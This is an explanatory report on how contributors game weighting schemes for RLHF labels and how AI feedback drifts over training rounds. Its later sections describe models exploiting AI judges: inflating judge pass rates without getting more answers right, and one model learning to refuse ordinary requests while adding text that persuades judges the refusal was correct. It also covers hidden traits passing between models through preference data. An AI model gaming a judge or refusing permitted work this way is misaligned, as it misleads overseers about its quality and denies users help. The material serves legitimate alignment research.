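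## How contributors can manipulate a weighting scheme

Methods that estimate expertise from data assume that people would label the same way if nobody were scoring them. But contributors who know that a score sets their pay or influence have reason to change their labels. They can exaggerate, earn a good score and then misuse it, copy the majority, open extra accounts, or hand the work to an AI model and collect the higher rate for human judgement. No defence works against all of these, and some increase the reward for other kinds of manipulation.

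### Exaggerated judgements

Suppose five people score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10. Four raters with a weight of 1 give it 4, 5, 5 and 6, and an expert with a weight of 3 thinks it deserves 7. The weighted mean is 5.9. If the expert reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 7.1, which is much closer to the 7 the expert wanted. In general, a contributor can move a weighted mean by

share of the total weight × change in the reported score,

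which here is 3/7 × 3, or about 1.3 points.

A weighted median resists this. Counting the expert's score three times gives 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, with a median of 6. If the expert reports 10 instead of 7, the median is still 6. The expert could move it only by reporting less than 6, which would push the result further from 7. The weighted median is strategyproof in this case, meaning that no contributor gains by misreporting a judgement, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and everyone prefers results closer to their own honest score.

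The other raters can exaggerate too. If all five keep adjusting their reports under the weighted mean until nobody can gain from another change, three of them report 1, the rater who wants a 6 reports 9, and the expert reports 10. The weighted mean is then 6, the same as the honest median, but nobody could tell from these reports what the raters really thought.

The median also has drawbacks. It ignores how far the expert's score is from the middle, even when the expert is honest and has noticed something important. It doesn't prevent one contributor from controlling the result either. With a weight of 5, the expert would have more than half of the total weight, and the median would be whatever the expert reported.

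Most preference labels are choices between two answers, so labellers can't exaggerate by giving an extreme score. But the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Someone whose preference for polite answers is worth one point on the model's scale would honestly choose them about 73% of the time, other things being equal. If that person chooses them every time, the model infers a much stronger preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if labellers can misreport which side they favour but not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote.

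### Earning, copying and multiplying influence

A good record can protect a contributor who later turns dishonest. An annotator who gets 190 of 200 gold questions right has a log-odds weight of 2.94. If she then deliberately gets 20 more wrong, her recorded accuracy falls to 86% and her weight to 1.85, still above the 1.73 of an honest annotator with 85% accuracy. If she lies only on questions that aren't gold questions, her weight doesn't change. Counting only recent answers reduces the protection a good record gives, but accuracy estimates based on few answers are much noisier.

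Scores based on agreement also reward copying. The annotator in the earlier example gets 95% of factual items right, but her minority values cut her weight to 0.30. Suppose that on the contested half of the items she instead reports what she expects the majority to choose, and guesses correctly 90% of the time. Her agreement rises to 92.5% and her weight to 2.5, about eight times as much. She gains influence on factual questions by no longer reporting her own values, which makes the majority look more united than it is.

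Hao and Duan prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) that weights estimated by methods like Dawid-Skene give workers an incentive to side with the majority, because doing so can make them look more reliable. The platform may then fail to find its most accurate worker, however long it collects data.

Opening more accounts is a cruder way to gain influence. Ten accounts with a weight of 1 each have the same influence as one account with a weight of 10. A platform could discount accounts that always agree, but this would also discount sincere people who share a view. People can also open new accounts to escape bad records, so a platform has to give newcomers, even honest ones, little weight at first.

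### What one strategic labeller can do to RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers who choose their labels to influence how the trained model will behave. In their setup, k people each label a fixed set of n pairs of answers. Each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or politeness, using their own weights. A dishonest labeller labels as if their weights were different. Training is strategyproof if labelling dishonestly never gets anyone a model they value more than the one they would get by labelling honestly, whatever the others do.

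The researchers proved that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises a cautious estimate of the labellers' average satisfaction. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, makes the least satisfied labeller as satisfied as possible, so people have a reason to seem less satisfied than they are.

With the first method, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about. As a simplified example, suppose nine labellers put a weight of 1 on accuracy and a tenth puts −1 on it, for a total of 8. Suppose also that the inaccurate answers all end with a proverb, and that none of the ten cares about proverbs. Accurate answers would win easily if everyone reported honestly, but if the tenth labeller pretends to put a weight of 9 on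 proverbs, the inaccurate answers win by 9 to 8. The honest labels can't offset this because the other nine labellers have no preference about proverbs to report.

Guaranteeing honesty can also greatly reduce how well a method satisfies labellers on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one where no labeller can gain by misreporting) achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, the limit is a tenth, and collecting more data doesn't raise it. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if nobody can manipulate a voting rule, it must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller goes badly if the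 other nine want the opposite, and choosing between two options goes badly if everyone dislikes both.

This is a worst case over all possible preferences and options, so a developer can do better by assuming more about the problem. The researchers assume that a model can combine features freely, with any amount of one alongside any amount of another. They then propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

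1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. The margins of error make this a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

In the proverb example, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for proverbs, whether the tenth labeller claims a weight of 9 or 900 for proverbs.

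The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can shift the medians. With d features, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many labels per person halve it. The trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the labelled pairs cover the model's options. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. Going from 10 labellers to 100 would take 100 times as many labels from each person to keep the second term the same.

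These results are all mathematical, and their assumptions are a poor fit for chatbots. They assume that the features are known in advance and can be combined freely, but an answer can't be both extremely brief and extremely thorough. The proof also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labellers. If 49% of people care deeply about privacy and 51% don't care at all, the median weight on privacy is zero. A developer who used the median would protect the result from exaggeration but ignore the honest preference of a large minority.

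### Weights that reward honest reports

When a platform later learns the truth, it can design its weights to reward honesty. Hao and Duan's main example is a navigation app whose users report the probability that a road is congested. In California, nearly 40,000 sensors in the road surface later show whether it was.

The formula has to be chosen with care, because some formulas reward workers for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the app gives a worker a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and 0 otherwise, where the outcome is 1 for congestion and 0 for none. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely and reports 0.6 has an expected weight of 0.3, because they get 0.5 if the road is congested and 0 if it isn't. Reporting 0.8 doubles the expected weight to 0.6, because they then get 1 if the road is congested.

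Hao and Duan propose this rule instead:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error),

where α is a small number. The same worker has an expected squared error of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.28 for reporting 0.8 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so honesty is the best policy. Small changes to the formula can undo this. A popular method called Hedge also uses the squared error but lowers the weight exponentially, and Hao and Duan prove that exaggeration can pay under it.

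They also prove that under their rule the app's average error approaches that of its best worker. A median doesn't achieve this, because it never gives the best worker full control. But their rule works only if someone eventually learns the right answer, which they note is not the case for ordinary crowdsourcing. Nor is it the case for a question like how bluntly a chatbot should criticise a business plan, because no sensor can measure the answer.

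The rule also assumes that workers want weight, or the pay that comes with it, for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that labellers care about the final model. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a particular company could report honestly for months and then lie on the few questions that affect that recommendation.

### AI output sold as human judgement

Giving human labels priority makes it profitable to pass off AI labels as human. An annotator who asks a chatbot for the answer saves time and still gets paid for human work. Premiums for expertise similarly give annotators a reason to misstate their qualifications. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, give false answers to screening questions about their background or experience to get better-paid work.

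Passing off AI labels as human does more damage when human labels carry more weight. Suppose a developer gives 500 human labels a weight of 100, so that together they match 50,000 AI labels. If 30% of the "human" labels come from a model, those 150 labels have as much influence as 15,000 labels declared as AI, and people supply only 35% of the training signal instead of 50%.

They also distort the correction of biased AI labels. In the earlier example, people preferred answer A 60% of the time and an AI judge preferred it 75% of the time. If 30% of the human sample secretly came from the same judge, the sample would show a 64.5% preference for A. The measured gap would be 10.5 points instead of 15, and the developer would adjust the AI labels to 64.5% instead of 60%.

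The 30% in these examples is realistic for written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

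Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

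None of these figures measures how often annotators let a model choose between two answers. The rate could be lower, because clicking takes less effort than writing, or higher, because a click is harder to trace. The 44 researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of them. Clicks have no writing style, so researchers would have to rely on timing and patterns across many labels.

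Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones, even in text. Existing detectors get much worse when someone paraphrases the text or when it comes from an unfamiliar setting. Only five of the 44 researchers in the study had used one. Many of the 44 had warned workers against using AI, disabled copying and pasting or added attention checks, but had still found AI-written answers. Six kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

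Imperfect detectors also flag honest workers. Suppose that 34% of workers use AI and that a detector flags 80% of them, along with 10% of the others. About one in five flagged workers would then be innocent. Docking pay on this basis would be unfair, and it would give honest workers a reason to make their answers look less polished.

Poor human work is a problem even when no AI is involved. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor quality, but still had to pay them all. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students. A developer who pays extra for human labels without vetting may get careless work that doesn't reflect human judgement.

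### Monitoring and bonuses

An expert can catch careless annotators by checking a sample of their labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many checks this takes for preference labels. In their model, an annotator judges a fraction of the items carefully and labels the rest at random. On three of four preference datasets, distinguishing good annotators from poor ones took roughly 100 to 500 checks per person, even under optimistic assumptions. Many of the pairs were hard to choose between, so even a careful annotator would often disagree with the expert. The researchers point out that a company that can afford so many checks could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

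They suggest showing annotators some items twice instead. If a careful annotator still guesses on repeated items with probability δ, the two labels agree with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

This test needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual values. How well it works depends on δ. If careful annotators repeat their choices 95% of the time, it takes roughly 110 repeated items to tell someone who is always careful from someone who is careful on 80% of items, with a 5% chance of error either way. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices only 68% of the time. If careful people can do no better than that, the same test takes almost 1,900 repeated items.

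The test also works only if careless answers are random. An annotator who has a model answer every question and submits the answers as their own will be perfectly consistent if the model always gives the same reply to the same question, so a bonus for consistency would reward this annotator.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to pay for measured quality, a fixed bonus for everyone above a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the score. Both fall short of what a company could achieve if it observed quality perfectly. Monitoring four times as many items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to a little less than half under the fixed bonus. No other contract improves faster than steadily rising pay. This result concerns how much effort people put in, so it doesn't apply to someone who works hard at promoting a cause or a company.

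### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it can reward honesty without knowing the right answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests it as a source of RLHF methods. The simplest version pays people for agreeing, which can encourage them to copy the answer they expect others to give. If someone prefers a gentle reply but expects 70% of others to choose a blunt one, answering dishonestly raises their chance of being paid, by their estimate, from 30% to 70%.

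The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than people expected. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The answer then earns

log(actual share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and the prediction earns a separate score for accuracy. Suppose that 30% of people choose the gentle reply, while the average prediction was 20%. The gentle reply earns log(30/20), or 0.41. If the average prediction for the blunt reply was 80%, it earns log(70/80), or −0.13, even though most people chose it.

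This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Those who prefer the gentle reply usually expect that preference to be more common than other people do, so they expect choosing it to earn more. For questions of value, this is an advantage over reliability scores that penalise every minority view.

Under peer prediction, honest answers earn the most only if most other contributors are honest too. A group can also earn well by coordinating its answers and predictions. Undisclosed AI use is a bigger problem, because a popular chatbot gives thousands of annotators the same answer. An annotator who expects the others to consult it has a reason to do the same, whatever their own preference, and the payments would then reward agreement with the chatbot.

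### Caps and identity checks

Capping each contributor's weight limits the damage one liar can do, but makes the result somewhat less accurate. Suppose an expert is right 99% of the time and five annotators are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The expert's log-odds weight is 4.60, more than the five annotators' weights combined, so the expert always decides the outcome.

| | Expert honest | Expert lying |
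| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 99.0% right | 0% right |
| Weight capped at 2 | 96.5% right | 53% right |

With the cap, four annotators who agree can overrule the expert. The cap makes results 2.5 percentage points worse when the expert is honest, but it is worth using if the expert lies on more than about 5% of questions. A cap makes the most sense on questions where someone would gain from a particular answer, such as which company's product a chatbot should recommend.

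A cap on each account also makes extra accounts more valuable. Someone limited to a weight of 2 can get 10 by controlling five accounts, so a cap needs identity checks to work. In 2022, Twitter (now X) required contributors to Birdwatch, an early version of its fact-checking programme, to have a phone number verified by a trusted US carrier, no recent rule violations and at least six months on the platform. Newcomers could write notes only after earning a score of five by rating other people's notes well.

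Such requirements make each extra account more expensive, but they also exclude honest people who are new or lack the right kind of phone contract. They show that a person controls the account but not that the person made the judgement, since an annotator who passes every identity check can still paste the question into a chatbot.

### Community Notes

Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, is a programme in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It is one of the largest working systems that gives human and AI contributors different powers. AI may write notes, but only people may rate them, a rule that still applied in autumn 2026. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour, and X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme,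 write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that human raters decide which notes appear. DiResta likewise describes, in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), a requirement that enough raters with different perspectives agree.

The scoring algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its core formula:

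predicted rating = average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm estimates all the terms from past ratings. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either −1 or 1. If both sides rate a note 1, its estimated helpfulness is 0.5 and it can appear. If one side rates it 1 and the other 0, its estimated helpfulness is 0, and more ratings of 1 from the first side don't raise it. (The real algorithm also pulls estimates towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings.) Adding accounts on one side therefore helps a manipulator much less than it would in a simple vote.

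Other rules address copying and careless rating. According to documentation from 2024, Community Notes gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful. A rating affects the rater's own score only if it is submitted before the note's status is first decided, or before a later reversal between helpful and not helpful. Raters therefore can't build a good record by waiting to see the outcome and agreeing with it.

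AI writers face stricter entry rules than human writers once did. According to Miller and colleagues, each needs an account with a verified email address and phone number, and must pass automatic quality checks on 50 trial notes. Its daily limit then depends on

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes,

counted over the last 14 days. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Because the window is short, an AI writer can't rely for long on a reputation it earned months ago.

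X also labels notes from AI writers as AI-generated, which doesn't seem to put raters off. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and those at either extreme. An AI writer on X can take part openly and gains influence by writing notes that people find helpful, so it has little reason to pose as a person. Paid annotators who use AI have a reason to hide it, because they lose their pay if they admit it.

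By June 2026, the largest AI writer supplied 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown as helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. X runs this writer, so X has a lot of influence over which notes people consider, even though it can't decide which ones appear. The writer also deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves raters' time but gives the first few raters unusual power over its notes.

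Some people try to manipulate the ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's posts as not helpful, but the note reached "helpful" status.

Simulations suggest that larger campaigns could succeed. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes with a particular slant. Even without coordination, when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, every published note was unhelpful. The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the outcome. It worked well when there were few bad raters, but no longer identified them once there were enough to change the outcomes. Dawid-Skene fails in the same way when copies of one AI judge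 form a majority.

These simulations may overstate the current danger. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that the deployed system has additional components to counter abuse and organised rating campaigns. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds and added a second scoring model since late 2025, but also cites evidence that well-placed accounts can fake agreement across political lines. A rule that only people may rate works only if X can tell when a contributor's ratings come from a model.

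Requiring agreement across viewpoints also blocks many honest notes. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 reached helpful status, and those took 26 hours on average. X can leave a disputed post without a note, but a chatbot has to give an answer when a user asks whether to report a flatmate who drives after a seizure. A developer who used the same rule for preference labels would get judgements that are hard to manipulate on questions where opposing groups agree, but would need another way to decide the rest.

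## How AI feedback can drift from human values over repeated training

Developers train models in rounds. The current version answers prompts, judges compare the answers, and training on those comparisons produces the next version, which may help judge later rounds. Drift occurs when what AI feedback rewards moves further from what people value over successive rounds.

If an AI judge has a fixed bias, such as always overrating long answers by the same amount, the models it trains will write answers that are too long, but the answers will stop getting longer once they reach the length the judge rates highest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a result of this kind for simple statistical models. When the same verifier filters the synthetic data in every round, the trained model converges to what the verifier treats as correct. This improves the model if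 the verifier is unbiased and makes it worse if the verifier is badly biased. A developer can measure a fixed bias once and correct for it, but must measure drift repeatedly because the judge, the answers or the people change between rounds.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case in which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures when it trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The habit grew over several generations of models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of these mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread them to other modes. OpenAI became concerned as more employees reported the goblin references, and no drop in test scores pointed to the cause.

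### A simple model of drift

Let d be the distance between AI feedback and people's values, for example how many percentage points more often than people the AI judge prefers the longer answer. Suppose that each round's judge comes from the previous model, so it inherits d and adds a new bias b. Human labels supply a share s of the signal and pull the result back. Then

d(next) = (1 − s) × (d + b).

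This is an illustration, and nobody has measured b for a real chatbot. The distance stops changing when d(next) equals d, which happens at

d = b(1 − s)/s.

The fraction (1 − s)/s is the total weight of the AI labels divided by the total weight of the human labels. With 500 human labels and 50,000 AI labels per round, the distance settles at 100b if all labels count equally, and at 20b if each human label counts five times as much as an AI label. With no human labels, the distance grows by b every round, without limit.

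| Human weight | Human share | Distance after 10 rounds | Final distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human labels | 0% | 10b | No limit |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5b | 100b |
| 5 | 4.8% | 7.7b | 20b |
| 10 | 9.1% | 6.1b | 10b |
| 100 | 50% | 1.0b | 1b |

If the judge had a fixed bias instead, the distance would be (1 − s) × b in every round and could never exceed b. Because the judge's bias is not fixed, a one-point bias that hardly matters in a single round can grow to a distance of 20 points at a human weight of 5. That weight cuts the final distance by four fifths compared with equal weights but makes little difference over the first ten rounds, so a developer who compared the two weights after a few rounds might wrongly conclude that the choice didn't matter.

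The model leaves out a great deal:

- Values have many dimensions, and biases in different directions may cancel.
- The bias b may shrink as judges improve, or grow as models learn to exploit them.
- Human labels may be wrong or out of date, and people's values may move.
- A percentage can't go past 100, so a large final distance means only that the bias has taken over.
- Developers can restart from an earlier model, correct the judge or discard a bad round.

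Research on model collapse, the degradation of models that train on their own output, supports the prediction that a steady supply of human data limits the damage. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) tested an image generator trained repeatedly on a growing, unlabeled mix of real and generated images. The generator beat its starting point in every round after the second when generated images made up 25% or 75% of the new data, but it never did with only generated images. Training on the real images alone gave better results than training on the mixture, so labeling them would have helped further. The experiment ran once per mixture and measured image quality, so it is weak evidence of how much human input is needed when training on preferences.

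Some of this research also calculates the best weight for real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when each round uses equal amounts of real and synthetic data, real data should get about 62% of the total weight, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds that the best share is at least half in the settings it studies. For estimating an average with 100 times as much synthetic data as real data, the same reasoning gives real data a share of about 10%, so each real item counts roughly 10 times as much as a synthetic one. But this weight is best only for random errors. A constant bias would still build up to nearly 10b, so a developer who suspects bias needs a larger weight or a different remedy.

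In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) call the exact minimum safe share of human data an open question. They prove a new guarantee because an earlier one can become meaningless for models with very many possible outputs.

### Models that judge themselves

Some methods use no human labels after the start, so s is zero. One of them has a model answer the same question many times and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Suppose six of ten answers share one mistake, three are right, and one is wrong in another way. The method rewards the six and gives nothing to the three, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. Training then makes the shared mistake more common in the next round.

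In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that errors in the reward accumulated as a small model trained on arithmetic, and more and more of them were rewards for wrong answers. In a separate test with artificial errors, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a sudden rise in the majority-vote reward coincided with a collapse in accuracy on separate test questions. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

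A more independent judge makes these methods more stable. Tan and colleagues set the reward by combining the answers of several models. This performed 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its labels from a separate reference model that changes more slowly than the model in training. These labels became steadily more accurate, while the accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell to zero. But freezing a judge can also hold a model back. When the researchers never updated the reference model, accuracy stayed at around 25%.

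Self-rewarding training can stall as well as drift. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's chosen and rejected answers became more alike over the rounds, until the model learned almost nothing from comparing them. The proposed remedy takes the rejected answers from an earlier model and the chosen ones from a later model.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but the reward it studies is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Training on this reward makes a model more certain of what it already tends to write. That may help with arithmetic if the model is usually right, but it adds no information about how bluntly people want a chatbot to criticise their business plans.

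### Models that learn to exploit a judge

Even a judge that never changes can become less accurate during training, because the model learns to produce the answers that the judge gets wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with school maths problems. A small Qwen model answered each problem several times and judged its own answers without seeing Zhou's answer key. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also stopped the model from reasoning at length, which left it plenty of room for error.

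After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In a five-round test, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training method.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

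(share wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers) − (share right × rate of rejecting right answers).

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so fooling the judge adds little to the pass rate of a model that is usually right. When Zhou let the model reason and it was right 84% of the time, the gap was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model was right 89% of the time, the judge's pass rate stayed slightly below the true rate. Results also varied between runs. With a Gemma model, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

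Adding judges from other companies was not enough. Zhou tried a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of the original model's wrong answers and 55% of the trained model's, although training had used only the Qwen judge. When Zhou trained a model against the panel itself, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. This fits the evidence that AI judges share many of their mistakes.

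A judge told to recompute the solution accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's. In a stricter version, where the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, training produced no inflation. The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though, and on coding tasks the method made the weakest judge worse. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which a question about bluntness doesn't have. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to written criteria on open-ended tasks, but did not test this.

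Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied training on general requests with no answer key. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge, trained smaller judges on its scores, and then used the smaller judges to train three language models. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most of the language models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from these judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this.

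One model trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. Researchers found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. The problem had seemed solved because the gold judge's scores rose too. The same model also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge. A person reading a handful of answers would have noticed the strategy at once, so this is strong evidence against relying on a second AI judge to audit the first.

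Agreement on a fixed test also failed to predict which judges would stay reliable during training. A judge that had detailed scoring criteria but didn't reason agreed with the gold judge at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best reasoning judge scored 0.89. Training against the first judge made the gold judge's scores collapse, while training against the second did not. A developer who sets an AI judge's weight from its agreement with people before training may therefore be relying on the wrong measure.

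A model can exploit a judge's errors only if it comes across them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted any maths answer in a certain format. A model seeded with such answers began exploiting the judge at training step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. An unseeded model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models exploited weaker judges from the same family sooner, and cites another study with the same result.

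AI judgements can stay close to human ones. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing how far each model's training had gone. Agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.79 for the AI judge and 0.81 for a person. However, this judge only evaluated the models, and a different one supplied their rewards, so training did not reward the models for fooling it.

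The judge in *PROBE* (2026) did supply rewards, and it did much worse. The researchers trained an AI auditor to provoke other AI systems into breaking company rules. During training, the judge went from reporting 133 breaches of one rule to reporting 302, but a fixed check written in code confirmed none of them. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases across four rules by hand. They disagreed with each other once, while the judge agreed with them about as often as it would have by chance.

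### Preferences that pass between models

An AI judge can also favour a new model because that model was trained on answers from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

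The leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o prefers its student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that same student 40% of the time, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 10 points above that average, an excess of 20%. The leakage score is the average of the two judges' excesses.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
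| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the students learned from AI preference labels through DPO instead of copying whole answers. It rose with the proportion of synthetic data, with no threshold below which it disappeared, and was strongest on subjective questions such as writing.

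Judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Style and format accounted for much of the judges' preference for their own students. For GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the preference score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Adjusting a judge's scores with a held-out set worked better than any prompt the researchers tried, reducing a related measure of bias, based on human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3.

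Models can even pass preferences to other models through data that seem unrelated to those preferences, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), student models acquired a teacher model's preference for certain animals from numbers the teacher produced in an unrelated visual task. The effect varied a lot between animals and models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that did not share a starting point, data or architecture, although earlier work had suggested that teacher and student must start from the same model.

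*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which covers preference labels, has the most relevant result for training on values. The researchers used a teacher model to select ordinary-looking pairs of answers that would carry a hidden trait. DPO on those pairs increased the trait in the student models, including four unrelated to the teacher. The researchers selected the pairs on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but it does mean that developers can't rule out a hidden preference by reading the pairs one at a time. The study also tests a method that infers a description of the hidden trait from the data, which could help developers check a dataset before they use it.

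### Human labels that go out of date

Human labels can become less useful between rounds even if people's values stay the same. A reward model learns from comparisons of the old model's answers, and the new model may write answers unlike any in those comparisons.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether fresh labels prevent this drift. In each of four training rounds, they collected labels on a small language model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions. A much larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. With labels from only one round, long training pushed the small model's true score below zero. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive however far the model had moved from its starting point. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap remained between the learned reward and the true one.

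Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the labels from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it often could not recover from earlier damage. Old labels are therefore still useful alongside new ones, at least when the standard behind them hasn't changed. It couldn't change in this experiment, because a fixed model stood in for people throughout.

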